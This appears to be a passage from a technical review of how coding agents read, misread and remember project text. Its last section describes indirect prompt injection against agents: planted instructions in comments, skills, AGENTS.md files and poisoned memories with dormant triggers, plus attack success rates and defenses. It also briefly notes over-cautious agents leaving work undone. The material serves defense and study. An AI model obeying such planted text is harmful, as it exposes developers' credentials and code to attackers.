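*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested notes that an agent writes and uses within one long run. The agent keeps a file on the current problem and its suspected cause, a log of findings and decisions, a file on dependencies between parts of the code, and a record of failed procedures. A short working brief contains the most recent and important entries.

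The harness makes sure the agent uses these files. It reminds the agent to update its notes after three edits, and if the agent makes 25 calls without reading the brief, it adds the brief to the context. Before certain edits, such as a change to a function's arguments, it searches for other code, tests and documentation that the edit might affect. If the agent seems stuck, for example because it keeps reading the same file, a separate model session can review the full log and suggest a next step.

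Zou and colleagues compared this with plain Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both.

| Test | Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: |
| RefactorBench | Complete series of changes finished | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench | Checks on related code and documentation passed | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, five tasks | Average score | 0.427 | 0.576 |
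| ChainSWE | Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE | Regressions | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE | Tool calls per run | 75 | 96 |
| ChainSWE | Time per run | 300 s | 383 s |

The second row shows the clearest gain. Agents often make the requested change but forget an import or a page of documentation elsewhere, and a written list of affected files helps them avoid this. The gain in the first row may be only one series, since the percentages are consistent with five and six out of 17.

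A regression is a test that passed before the agent's changes and fails afterward. Regressions rose from 16 to 23 even though the system is supposed to keep track of side effects, and Zou and colleagues don't explain why. An agent that fixes more bugs also changes more code, so it has more chances to break something. The harness also advises the agent to run the full test suite no more than once, at the end, so some regressions could go unnoticed until then.

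In one example, the notes prevented regressions. Plain Claude Code fixed a parser and stopped when the target tests passed, but the fix had broken ten other tests. With StateHarness, the agent had recorded that related tests passed earlier. It ran them again, found a new failure and narrowed its fix. In another example, though, the agent recorded that its results missed the target and that more work might be needed, but stopped anyway.

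The experiment tested the whole system, so the gains could have come from the notes, the reminders, the search for affected files or the second model. It also doesn't show that notes help from one session to the next, because the agent in ChainSWE received all the bugs in a single request and worked through them in one session.

### When a note is wrong

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong guess in conversation, because later sessions read the note without the reasoning that produced it. Suppose that in the first session the agent only guessed that `round_tax` was the cause, but wrote "Cause: round_tax" in the memory file. In the second session, the agent reads this as an established fact and spends its time on `money.py`. If it also copies the line into its new notes, the agent in a third session finds two notes that seem to confirm each other, although nobody tested the claim.

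An agent can reduce this risk by keeping guesses apart from results. In StateHarness, the current hypothesis has its own line, and when the agent changes its mind, the log keeps the old hypothesis and the reason for dropping it. The harness also rejects some edits that would delete log entries and checks the format of new ones. But it cannot check whether an entry is true, so it protects false entries too.

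Notes are more useful when they record how to check their claims. "Ran `pytest tests/billing`: all passed" gives the next session a command to repeat, while "billing works" doesn't. For claims about code, a note can include the commit, as in the example above, or a hash of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a knowledge map with such a hash, which a program can check. A harness could use it to mark a note as out of date before any model reads it. This catches notes that used to be true, but it misses notes that were wrong from the start if the file hasn't changed, and it can miss changes in other files that the note depends on.

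Notes about what to avoid need extra care, because an agent that follows them never tests whether they are wrong. StateHarness lets the agent keep using a procedure after one failure, has it check the output after a second failure with the same cause, and normally advises against the procedure only after a third. These records, like the others, start empty on each run, which limits how long a mistake can last but also discards whatever the agent got right.

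A person can check notes that should last longer. When a user asks Manus to remember something, such as always delivering results in Excel, Manus shows what it has learned and asks the user to accept or reject it. This works well for preferences because users know their own. They are less likely to notice that a note about `round_tax` is wrong, and an attacker may have planted that note.

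## When agents read the wrong text, or fail to use it

An agent can misunderstand a project even if nobody has left it a misleading note. In the tax example, `round_tax` in `money.py` rounded some refunds below zero. The agent's reading could fail in at least five ways:

- It never finds the text it needs. It searches for the error message, changes `invoice.py` and never opens `money.py`.
- The text is buried. The agent prints 3,000 lines of billing code that include the 12 lines of `round_tax`, and the model overlooks the faulty condition.
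- The text has changed. The agent reads `round_tax`, rewrites it, and later writes a test for the old version, which is still in its context.
- The agent reads the text but doesn't use it. It sees that `export.py` also calls `round_tax`, then forgets to check that file.
- The agent reads a summary instead of the source. A comment says that `round_tax` rounds to the nearest cent, but the code always rounds down.

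*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that the cause may lie outside the agent, in a search index that omits the file or doesn't yet include a recent change. A wrong patch alone doesn't reveal the cause, so researchers compare what an agent read with a list of the code it needed.

### Recall, precision and F1

As with search results, recall is the share of the needed lines that the agent read, and precision is the share of the lines it read that were needed. F1 combines the two:

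F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a fix requires 100 lines of existing code, and the agent reads 240 lines, including 60 of the needed ones. Its recall is 60/100 = 0.60, its precision is 60/240 = 0.25, and its F1 is 0.30/0.85 = 0.35. An agent can't get a good F1 by reading everything. If it printed a whole 10,000-line project, its recall would be 1, but its F1 would be only 0.02.

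These measures count every line equally, although one missing condition can ruin a fix and 180 extra lines may do no harm. An agent also has to look at some files to rule them out, so perfect precision isn't realistic.

### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (2026) applied these measures to 1,136 issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. It drew the issues from 4,497 tasks in four existing benchmarks, removing duplicates and favoring issues that few agents had solved or whose fixes touched many files or files far apart.

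Experienced developers then marked the code needed to fix each issue, which took about 40 minutes on average. They started from the real fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depended on. To check that the marked code was enough, the researchers gave GPT-5 only that code and five attempts to write a patch. If any attempt passed the tests, another developer removed code that looked redundant. If none did, two more developers marked the issue in turn, and all three agreed on a final version. The marked code averages about 460 lines across four files per issue. For 82 issues with more than one correct fix, the researchers repeated the tracing for each fix, and the results overlapped by 95%.

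The researchers logged the code that each agent viewed. Before submitting a patch, each agent also had to list the code it considered essential, and the main scores apply to that list. The table shows results for five agents, all using GPT-5, on a subset of 500 issues. A "block" is a definition such as a function or class.

| Agent | File F1 | Block F1 | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | Issues solved |
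| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.634 | 0.375 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.312 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 0.390 | 0.242 | 0.461 | 0.318 | 0.376 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.544 | 0.285 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 0.208 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.463 | 0.190 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.130 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.403 | 0.285 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.231 | 51.2% |

mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, did best on files and blocks. Agentless has a higher line F1, but this may come from a difference in calculation. Its 0.376 is exactly what the formula gives for its average recall and precision. The other agents' scores are well below what the formula gives, as happens when F1 is calculated for each issue and then averaged. Calculated Agentless's way, mini-SWE-agent's line F1 would be 0.40.

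A shell probably did well because searching for a name and printing the lines around it already finds much of the needed code. More elaborate methods mostly added irrelevant text. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, had about the same recall on blocks as the shell-based mini-SWE-agent (0.646 versus 0.645) but lower precision (0.258 versus 0.369).

Yet Prometheus solved 20 more of the 500 issues. Extra text lowers F1, but a model can often ignore that text, and solving an issue also depends on writing and testing the patch. Chance could also explain part of the difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar mismatch. With a new search tool, at least one needed file appeared in the results for 56% of tasks, up from 33%, but the average reward over 370 tasks rose by only 0.035.

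*ContextBench* also traces three failures in detail:

- Agentless had to fix a Django check that produces the error E028. It picked ten files from the words in the issue, and the file that produces the error wasn't among them. Agentless chooses its files before it edits, so its later steps worked on the wrong code. An exact search for "E028" would probably have found the right file.
- Prometheus read two methods of a dictionary class but not its constructor. It then gave the constructor a kind of input that it couldn't accept, and 26 tests failed.
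- OpenHands worked on a time zone bug that affected several databases. It listed the folders for SQLite and Oracle and even reproduced the bug in SQLite, but changed only the code for MySQL.

### Few large reads or many small ones

*ContextBench* compared four models in mini-SWE-agent. The column "Seen, not listed" gives the share of the needed code that the agent viewed but left off its final list.

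| Model | Reads per issue | Lines per read | Line recall | Line precision | Seen, not listed | Issues solved | Cost per issue |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 119 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 17.9% | 47.2% | $0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 30 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 19.6% | 53.0% | $0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 26 | 0.313 | 0.529 | 43.1% | 36.4% | $0.38 |
| Devstral 2 | 22.2 | 12 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 43.5% | 40.2% | $0.91 |

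GPT-5 read about 700 lines in total, in a few large chunks, while Devstral 2 read about 265 lines in many small ones but cost twice as much per issue. The extra calls probably explain part of the higher cost, although the models' prices also differ.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell between these extremes and solved the most issues, so the researchers recommend a balance, but four models are too few to separate the effect of reading style from that of general ability. The amount read probably matters too. Gemini 2.5 Pro read only about 200 lines per issue, less than half the average length of the marked code, so it was bound to miss much of that code.

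The final lists left out 18% to 44% of the needed code. The researchers interpret this as code that the agents saw but didn't use. The measure doesn't quite show that, because a model can rely on a function without listing it. But the two models that left out the most also solved the fewest issues, which is consistent with their interpretation.

### Newer models

Models newer than ContextBench's, which date from 2025, also see much more of the relevant code than they report. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 111 commits that had each introduced a real security flaw. The agents had to decide whether each commit was dangerous and list the code that supported their answer.

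In a separate check, GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when it saw only the commit, and in 75.1% when it also saw the marked code, which averaged about 120 lines. The table shows each agent's recall for blocks of needed code and the share of commits it called dangerous.

| Model | Needed code viewed | Needed code listed | Called dangerous |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
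| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8% | 33.6% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.7% | 32.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4% | 13.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.3% | 12.9% | 46.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.1% | 8.9% | 17.1% |

Every model viewed most of the needed code, but none listed more than about a third of it. They were better at listing the code that introduced the flaw (62% on average) than the definitions elsewhere that the changed code depended on (24%). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had helped draft the marked code, which may have raised their scores in the second column. The last column is a poor measure of how well the models judged the evidence, because every commit was dangerous and a model that always said so would score 100%.

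Agents also miss the right files altogether. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) examined logs of agents on 287 tasks, such as finding the source of a failed test. The agents opened none of the needed files in 27% to 35% of the tasks. When they did find one, they usually found it by the second or third step. One of the agents read only 3.2 files per task on average, so it may sometimes have stopped too early.

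Finding all the relevant code is much harder when a change affects many parts of a large system. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 combinations of model and harness on 100 such changes, in systems averaging 2.4 million lines of code. The human developers' versions changed 65 files on average. Claude Opus 5 solved the most tasks, 14%, in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a plain shell. With mini-SWE-agent, it finished fewer individual parts of the tasks and cost about $44 per task, compared with $15 with Claude Code.

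Peng and colleagues attribute the largest group of failures to agents not finding all the relevant code. When they gave three agents the file layout and interfaces of the real solution, the share of solved tasks rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, but no agent solved more than 34% of the tasks. The interfaces also revealed part of the design, so better searching alone would probably help less.

For ordinary bugs, pointing agents to the right place makes less difference. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), which analyzed 16,248 repair attempts, found that suggesting likely fault locations helped agents reach a needed file 0.1 to 2 steps sooner on average.

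Results from famous repositories may also make agents look better at finding code than they are. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) removed familiar cues from SWE-bench repositories, and success fell by 6.0% to 14.4%. The agents took extra steps, mostly to search and explore. ContextBench takes some of its issues from SWE-bench, so agents may do worse on a company's private code than on ContextBench.

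### Opening the right file and misreading it

An agent can find the right code and still misunderstand it. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning of four open-weight models in 400 attempts at issues from SWE-bench Pro. A separate model extracted about 191 checkable claims per attempt, and an agent compared each one with the repository and documentation. They found that 13.5% of the claims about existing code were false, compared with 5.5% of the claims about what the task required. Most of the false claims misdescribed real code. In one case, an agent claimed that the program already handled every numbered email field, but the program handled only the first two.

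The researchers traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false claims. But a false claim alone is a poor warning sign, since 96.7% of the successful attempts contained at least one. In the failed attempts, only about one false claim in 26 led to a fault in the patch. For many of the others, the agent either corrected the claim later or wrote a patch that didn't depend on it.

### How an agent's own edits make its context out of date

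Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *StateTape*, describe how a single edit can undermine what an agent has read. The agent has to make a function called `load_config` check its input. It reads `load_config` and a helper called `read_json`, then rewrites `load_config` to use a different file format and raise an error if a setting is missing. Its context now has three problems:

- The old copy of `load_config` is stale, meaning that it no longer matches the file.
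- The copy of `read_json` is still correct, but no longer needed, because nothing calls that function anymore.
- `start_server` calls `load_config` and now has to handle the new error, but the agent has never read `start_server`.

The task doesn't mention `start_server`, so searching for words from the task wouldn't find it. A function's behavior can also change while its text stays the same, for example if an edit to an import makes it call a different `load`. Edits can also make earlier test results out of date. Unless the harness removes or refreshes old results, stale text accumulates as the agent edits.

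To measure this, the researchers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 48 long tasks and examined its context just before 403 edits. On average, 73.4% of the tokens in context were unneeded. Stale text made up 72.3% of those, or about 53% of the whole context. The unneeded text grew from 4,400 tokens before the first edit to 23,000 after the thirtieth. The context was also missing 58.5% of the tokens the agent needed.

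These figures measure the number of stale tokens, not the mistakes those tokens cause. The agent's context normally also includes its edits, so the model could in principle work out the current version of a function. But Yen and colleagues found that models are bad at tracking long series of edits, and an old copy of a function is the kind of near-copy that Liu found distracts models.

Deleting old results by age is crude. At the 403 points, keeping only the ten most recent records would have removed 91.5% of the unneeded tokens, but also about 87% of the needed tokens the agent held.

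### Reading a summary instead of the source

In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) tested how much a summary of code leaves out. The test had three questions about the behavior of each of 15 classes from three Python projects, and the questions were based on each project's own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 45 questions using each of four versions of the code.

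| What the model read | Average tokens | Correct answers |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Source code | 1,124 | 27 of 45 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 165 | 4 of 45 |
| Summary by a 3-billion-parameter model | 180 | 4 of 45 |
| Function signatures and built-in documentation | 212 | 6 of 45 |

No summary led to a right answer where the source had led to a wrong one. The stronger model's summaries were no better than the small model's, so writing quality doesn't explain the gap. Length might explain some of it, because the summaries were limited to 180 tokens and written without a particular question to address. A sub-agent given the main agent's purpose could write a more useful summary. But a short general description is a poor basis for an edit that depends on exact behavior.

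A second experiment tested how much of the surrounding code a model needs. It used 70 issues that required changes to more than one file, and the model had to write each patch in one response, without running any tests.

| What the model read | Average tokens | Issues solved |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| The whole of each file to change | 25,426 | 19 of 70 |
| The code to change, with an outline of the rest | 8,629 | 23 of 70 |
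| Only the code to change | 6,876 | 25 of 70 |

The differences in issues solved could be due to chance. When Sam-Bodden repeated the last condition with identical settings, the model solved 23 issues instead of 25, and the outcome changed on six issues. The shorter versions also showed where to edit, which an agent normally has to find. Still, the model did at least as well with about a third of the text.

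This seems to conflict with *Skip the Compressor*, in which whole files led to more fixes than fragments did. The results probably differ because the fragments in that study often left out the files to edit, while Sam-Bodden always included the code to change, word for word. An agent should therefore read the exact code it will change, and can be more selective about the rest.

### Remedies

The obvious remedy for stale text is to reread files before editing. Yu and colleagues tested two systems that automate this. CORVUS puts the current text of the files it tracks into the context at every step. StateTape, their own system, keeps a map of a repository's functions and the calls between them, and uses it to find the functions affected by each edit. A small model then refreshes or removes the old text, prompts the agent to rerun outdated tests, and fetches code up to two calls away. The table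 shows the average percentage of tasks solved by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Method | SWE-EVO | SlopCodeBench | SWE-bench Pro |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Normal context | 48.6 | 7.1 | 59.0 |
| Hiding older results | 50.0 | 7.7 | 61.0 |
| Refreshing whole files (CORVUS) | 50.0 | 8.4 | 59.4 |
| StateTape | 53.5 | 9.8 | 62.2 |

Refreshing whole files helped only a little. StateTape did best with every model on every benchmark, and its small model used at most 4.7% as many tokens as the main agent. But SWE-EVO has only 48 tasks, so the gain there is two or three tasks per model.

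Rereading a file can't supply code that is in another file. At the 403 points before edits, reading the whole next file to be edited would have recovered 38.4% of the missing text, while StateTape recovered 68.1% with fewer tokens. So after changing what a function accepts, returns or raises, an agent should also look for the function's callers. None of these studies tested a simple instruction to do that.

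Running tests shows how the code behaves now and can catch an error whatever caused it. But a test suite checks only some behavior, and Wang and colleagues found that the benchmark's validation tests missed some faults caused by false claims. A failed test also may not lead the agent to the cause. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), agents repaired the wrong problem in 24% of failed command-line runs, and those repairs accounted for 39% of the wasted work. The paper recommends checking the suspected cause before continuing with a fix. Running tests is standard practice, but none of these studies measured how many reading errors it prevents.

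An agent can also be required to name the lines it relied on. ContextBench and VulContextBench both required this, but only to measure the agents' reading, so they don't show whether naming lines improves the agents' work. VulContextBench told agents to cite only code they had inspected and to check the line numbers, yet even the best list covered only 36% of the needed code. Such a list can give a reviewer a place to start, but it can't show that the agent considered everything important.

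*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separates three kinds of evidence: logs of the text the model received, citations of the text it supposedly used, and repeated runs with a passage removed. Only the repeated runs can estimate whether the passage affected the result, but they take too much compute for everyday work. A harness could use little compute to check that the agent had opened each cited line and that the line hadn't changed since. These studies didn't test such a check.

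The most direct remedy is to correct the agent's mistaken belief. Wang and colleagues replayed failed attempts with one false claim corrected just before the agent submitted its patch. The agent then fixed the related fault in 89.0% of cases, but only 11.5% of the corrections solved the whole task. The rest usually failed because the patch had other faults or the tests didn't cover the corrected behavior. The researchers already knew which claim had caused the fault, but an automatic checker would have to find it among many harmless mistakes.

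## Hostile instructions in the files agents read

An agent's reading errors are usually accidents, but an attacker can cause one deliberately by leaving text where an agent will find it. For example, a comment in a downloaded package might contain instructions for AI agents to send the developer's passwords to an outside address. The harness puts that comment in the context with the user's request, and the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens. If the model follows the instructions, the attacker has steered the agent without talking to it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct injection, in which the attacker is the person typing into the chat.

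*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the idea. One demonstration used a search assistant the researchers had built on GPT-4. An instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article led the model to run a particular search, which returned further instructions.

Older injection attacks exploit a program that fails to keep commands apart from data, and a programmer can fix the program. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that skills have no defined separation between commands and data. The same is true of most text that an agent reads. Harnesses label the parts of the context, such as the user's message or a tool result, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But this training only makes the model tend to respect those differences, and nothing enforces them.

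### What selective reading changes

A coding agent chooses what to read during the run, so nobody can review all of its input beforehand, as a user can before pasting a report into a chat. In the tax example, neither the user nor the agent knew at the start that the agent would read `money.py`. An agent may also open package documentation, bug reports and web pages written by strangers.

An agent that reads very little will miss most planted text, which gives it some protection. But an attacker can plant text where agents look first, such as in instruction files or in lines that match a common search. Planted text can also lead the agent to more planted text, as in the Wikipedia demonstration. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, includes one that imitates the aftermath of compaction, with a notice that the context was reset and an instruction to read certain files before continuing.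 Reading files is reasonable after a real compaction, so the instruction is hard to recognize as an attack.

### Who can write to what an agent reads

| Entry point | Who can write to it | How long it lasts |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Comments and documentation | Contributors to the project and to the packages it uses | Until someone removes the text or the package |
| Instruction file | Anyone who can change the repository or put a file in the folder where the agent starts | Every session in that folder |
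| Skill | Its author, and the owner of any web page it relies on | Until the user uninstalls it |
| Tool description | The operator of the MCP server | Until the user disconnects the server |
| Tool result | Anyone who can write a web page, bug report or message that the tool returns | Usually one session |
| Memory file | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it has read | Until someone deletes the note |

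More people can put text into tool results than into anything else an agent reads. In July 2026, Underhill reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could steer coding agents into accessing sensitive data. The agent acts with the developer's permissions, so the attacker doesn't need their own access to the data.

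Fewer people can write instruction files, skills and tool descriptions than other content an agent reads, but hostile text there is more dangerous. The model is supposed to follow that text, so an attacker doesn't have to pass off data as an instruction. Because skill descriptions load with every session, a hostile one can affect even an agent that never opens the skill.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 157 skills that its researchers had confirmed as malicious. Of the 632 vulnerabilities, 84.2% were in the plain text of SKILL.md rather than in a script. The most common types were running a script from a remote server (25.2%), manipulating the agent's behavior, for example to suppress security warnings (18.8%), and collecting passwords or other credentials (17.7%). A conventional malware scanner looks for harmful code, so it would have little to examine in most of these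 cases.

A skill that isn't malicious can also expose an agent to attackers if it fetches instructions from elsewhere. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, or about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Users had installed those skills 6.7 million times.

### Why a planted memory is worse than a bad web page

A hostile web page normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent copies text from the page into a memory file, that text remains after the session ends, and the agent reads it in later sessions as its own note. Closing the page or clearing the tool result does not remove the copy in the file.

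A planted note also gets another chance to work each time a session loads it, without further work by the attacker. If each load has a 2% chance of steering the agent and the sessions are independent, the chance that the note works at least once in 50 sessions is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, compared with 2% for the same text on a page that the agent reads once. The 64% figure is probably too high because real sessions aren't fully independent. An attack that fails against a model once is likely to fail again.

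*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, assumes an attacker who can add text to one tool result in one session but can't change the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software. The effects may not appear until several sessions later. *MemPoison* (2026) describes notes that stay dormant until a request contains a certain trigger, so a developer who tests the agent after a suspicious visit may find nothing wrong.

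The note doesn't have to look like a command, which makes it hard to filter. In the *AgentLAB* (2026) attacks, poisoned memories supplied invented user preferences or justifications, and the agent then carried out tasks it would normally refuse. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defenses against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

### How often attacks succeed

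Published attack success rates range from under 1% to 100%, depending on the agent, the task and how hard the attacker tries. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Maloyan and colleagues in which 50% to 80% of attacks on Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor succeeded.

More recent tests have mostly found lower rates. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested Codex and Claude Code on 30 cases with hostile instructions in emails, files and web pages. The attacks succeeded in seven cases on Codex (23.3%) and five on Claude Code (16.7%), a difference too small to rank the two. Claude Code also did substantially less of its assigned work.

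*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested whether the wording of the user's request matters when a repository contains hostile text. In one task, the agent had to set up a project whose configuration file contained the attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, in parentheses, the percentage of runs in which the agent raised an alert.

| Agent | Standard request | Vague, with social framing | Short and indirect | Vague, with typos |
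| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0 (33.3) | 32.5 (35.0) | 17.5 (30.0) | 37.5 (25.0) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0 (32.5) | 25.0 (50.0) | 12.5 (22.5) | 32.5 (40.0) |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1 (20.0) | 11.4 (25.7) | 8.6 (22.9) | 17.1 (28.6) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 (38.9) | 5.4 (13.5) | 5.6 (13.9) | 14.3 (14.3) |

The percentages are consistent with about 40 runs per cell, so most differences between wordings amount to a few runs. The harness seems to matter more. With the standard request, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 nearly twice as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and in another task the rates were 51.3% and 11.8%. Users also can't rely on the agent to warn them. When the attack was in a test file, it succeeded in 17.5% of runs with GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the agent raised no alerts.

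*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest test, a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models used for coding, tool use and operating a computer. An attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. These rates are low partly because they include every failed draft of an attack, whereas a real attacker needs only one text that works. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on 44% to 81% of tries against other models.

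### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Digital Applied (2026) quotes coding figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5. Attackers who adapted to Fable 5 succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

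OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6 are higher but come from a different test, so they don't show which company's models are safer. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks, which arrive through files and tools, succeeded 3.77% of the time on the Sol version, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, so indirect attacks are evidently harder to stop.

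A low attack success rate in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one success came within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. *LivePI* tested the same model with four attacks delivered through links to repositories. Two worked on Opus 4.6, and all four worked on each of the other four models tested.

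The figures for the graphical interface also show how much repeated attempts help. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time. But after 200 attempts, the attacks had still failed in about a fifth of the cases. So some cases are much easier to attack than others, and an average success rate is a poor guide to the weakest one.

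### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack on one of the company's customers. A coding agent was working in the customer's Downloads folder when it tried to install a package that security researchers already knew to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in that folder, disguised as ordinary engineering notes. Forever's software stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran.

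Nobody found out how the file got there. Forever points out that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and can choose its name and contents. An operating system normally asks for approval before it runs a downloaded program, but it treats a text file as harmless. Forever also reports reproducing the attack on Codex and Claude Code.

Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its post is also advertising. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that nobody has independently checked Forever's figures, including its claim that about half of its customers run an agent inside Downloads. The weakness exists whether or not that figure is right, because agents follow the instruction file in the folder where they start. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have nothing to patch. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*,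 recommends never starting an agent in a folder that other people or programs can fill, and treating instruction files like code that is about to run.

### Marking untrusted text and training models to ignore it

The defense with the least overhead is to put markers around outside text and tell the model that anything between them is data, which adds a few tokens per tool result. StruQ, a system summarized in *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026), also gives instructions and data separate channels and trains the model to treat them differently. Some products apply the idea to notes as well. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reconstructs the prompt of Anthropic's consumer chatbot, which includes an instruction to treat stored memories as potentially adversarial.

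Hostile instructions are difficult for coding agents to handle because some text in files should be followed. An agent that treated AGENTS.md only as data would ignore the warning about a slow test suite, and one that treated a README the same way would often ignore instructions for running the program. A marker shows where text came from, but the model still has to decide whether to act on it.

Training can improve that judgment. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models and rewarded it for successful attacks. In the public competition, robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, which is good evidence that training matters. Training can also make a model too cautious, which may be why Claude Code left work undone in *AutoRedClaw*.

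Both defenses look better in a fixed test than against an attacker who keeps revising the text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defenses. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) ran such a test by training a separate attacking model against each defended model. It also found that injections written by hand in ordinary language succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on its target models, and a filter that looks for strange strings of characters wouldn't catch those.

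Anthropic's additional safeguards for Opus 4.6 were also weak against repeated attempts. In the graphical interface, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025). Other defenses therefore try to limit the damage from successful attacks.

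### Limiting what the agent can do afterward

A harness can restrict an agent once it has read outside material, for example by blocking network access until the user approves it. An attacker might then still control the agent but couldn't send passwords anywhere. But ordinary work often needs the same permissions. For example, an agent that has just read a package's documentation usually needs to download the package.

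OpenAI uses a narrower check called Safe Url, which, according to Blockchain News, detects when an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party. The user sees exactly what would be sent and has to confirm it, or the product blocks the action. This interrupts the user less often than a general ban, but it doesn't stop an attack that sends nothing, such as one that gets the agent to add a security flaw to the code. Sandboxes and read permissions also limit the damage.

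Another option is to give the untrusted text to a second model that has no tools. For example, the second model might read a web page to find which version of a package fixed a certain bug, and the harness would pass its answer to the acting model only if it was a version number. A hostile page could still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't pass a command to the acting model. An ordinary search sub-agent doesn't provide this protection because it replies in free text, and its summary can include the planted instruction.

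This defense requires an extra model call and loses detail. The loss was severe when Sam-Bodden replaced source code with summaries. An agent also has to see the exact text it edits, including any comments, so the defense suits web research better than programming. None of the studies above measured how many attacks it prevents.

### Reviewing and signing skills and instruction files

A team can require a second person to approve every change to an instruction file, as many teams already do for code. That is manageable for one short file, but reviewers of a large skill library need software to help them.

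Simple scanners look for suspicious patterns. *SkillsMetric* (2026) mentions one that caught all 11 samples in its own test, and assembled 266 hostile samples of 16 types to find out what such scanners miss. Harmful behavior can be hard to spot because an attacker can spread it over several files. *MalSkills* (2026) explains that the instructions, a script and a configuration file may each contribute one part of a theft. Scanners that go beyond handwritten rules can recognize more of these combinations, but injected text in the skill can mislead the scanner too. Running the skill in an isolated environment shows what it does there, but probably not what it would do under conditions that the test doesn't include.

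Plugin marketplaces record the hash of each approved version to try to ensure that users get the same files the reviewer saw. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the firm AIR Security disclosed a flaw in this process in September 2026. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the recorded version but never checked that the files they received matched it. An attacker could exploit this to run code on a developer's computer without the developer clicking anything.

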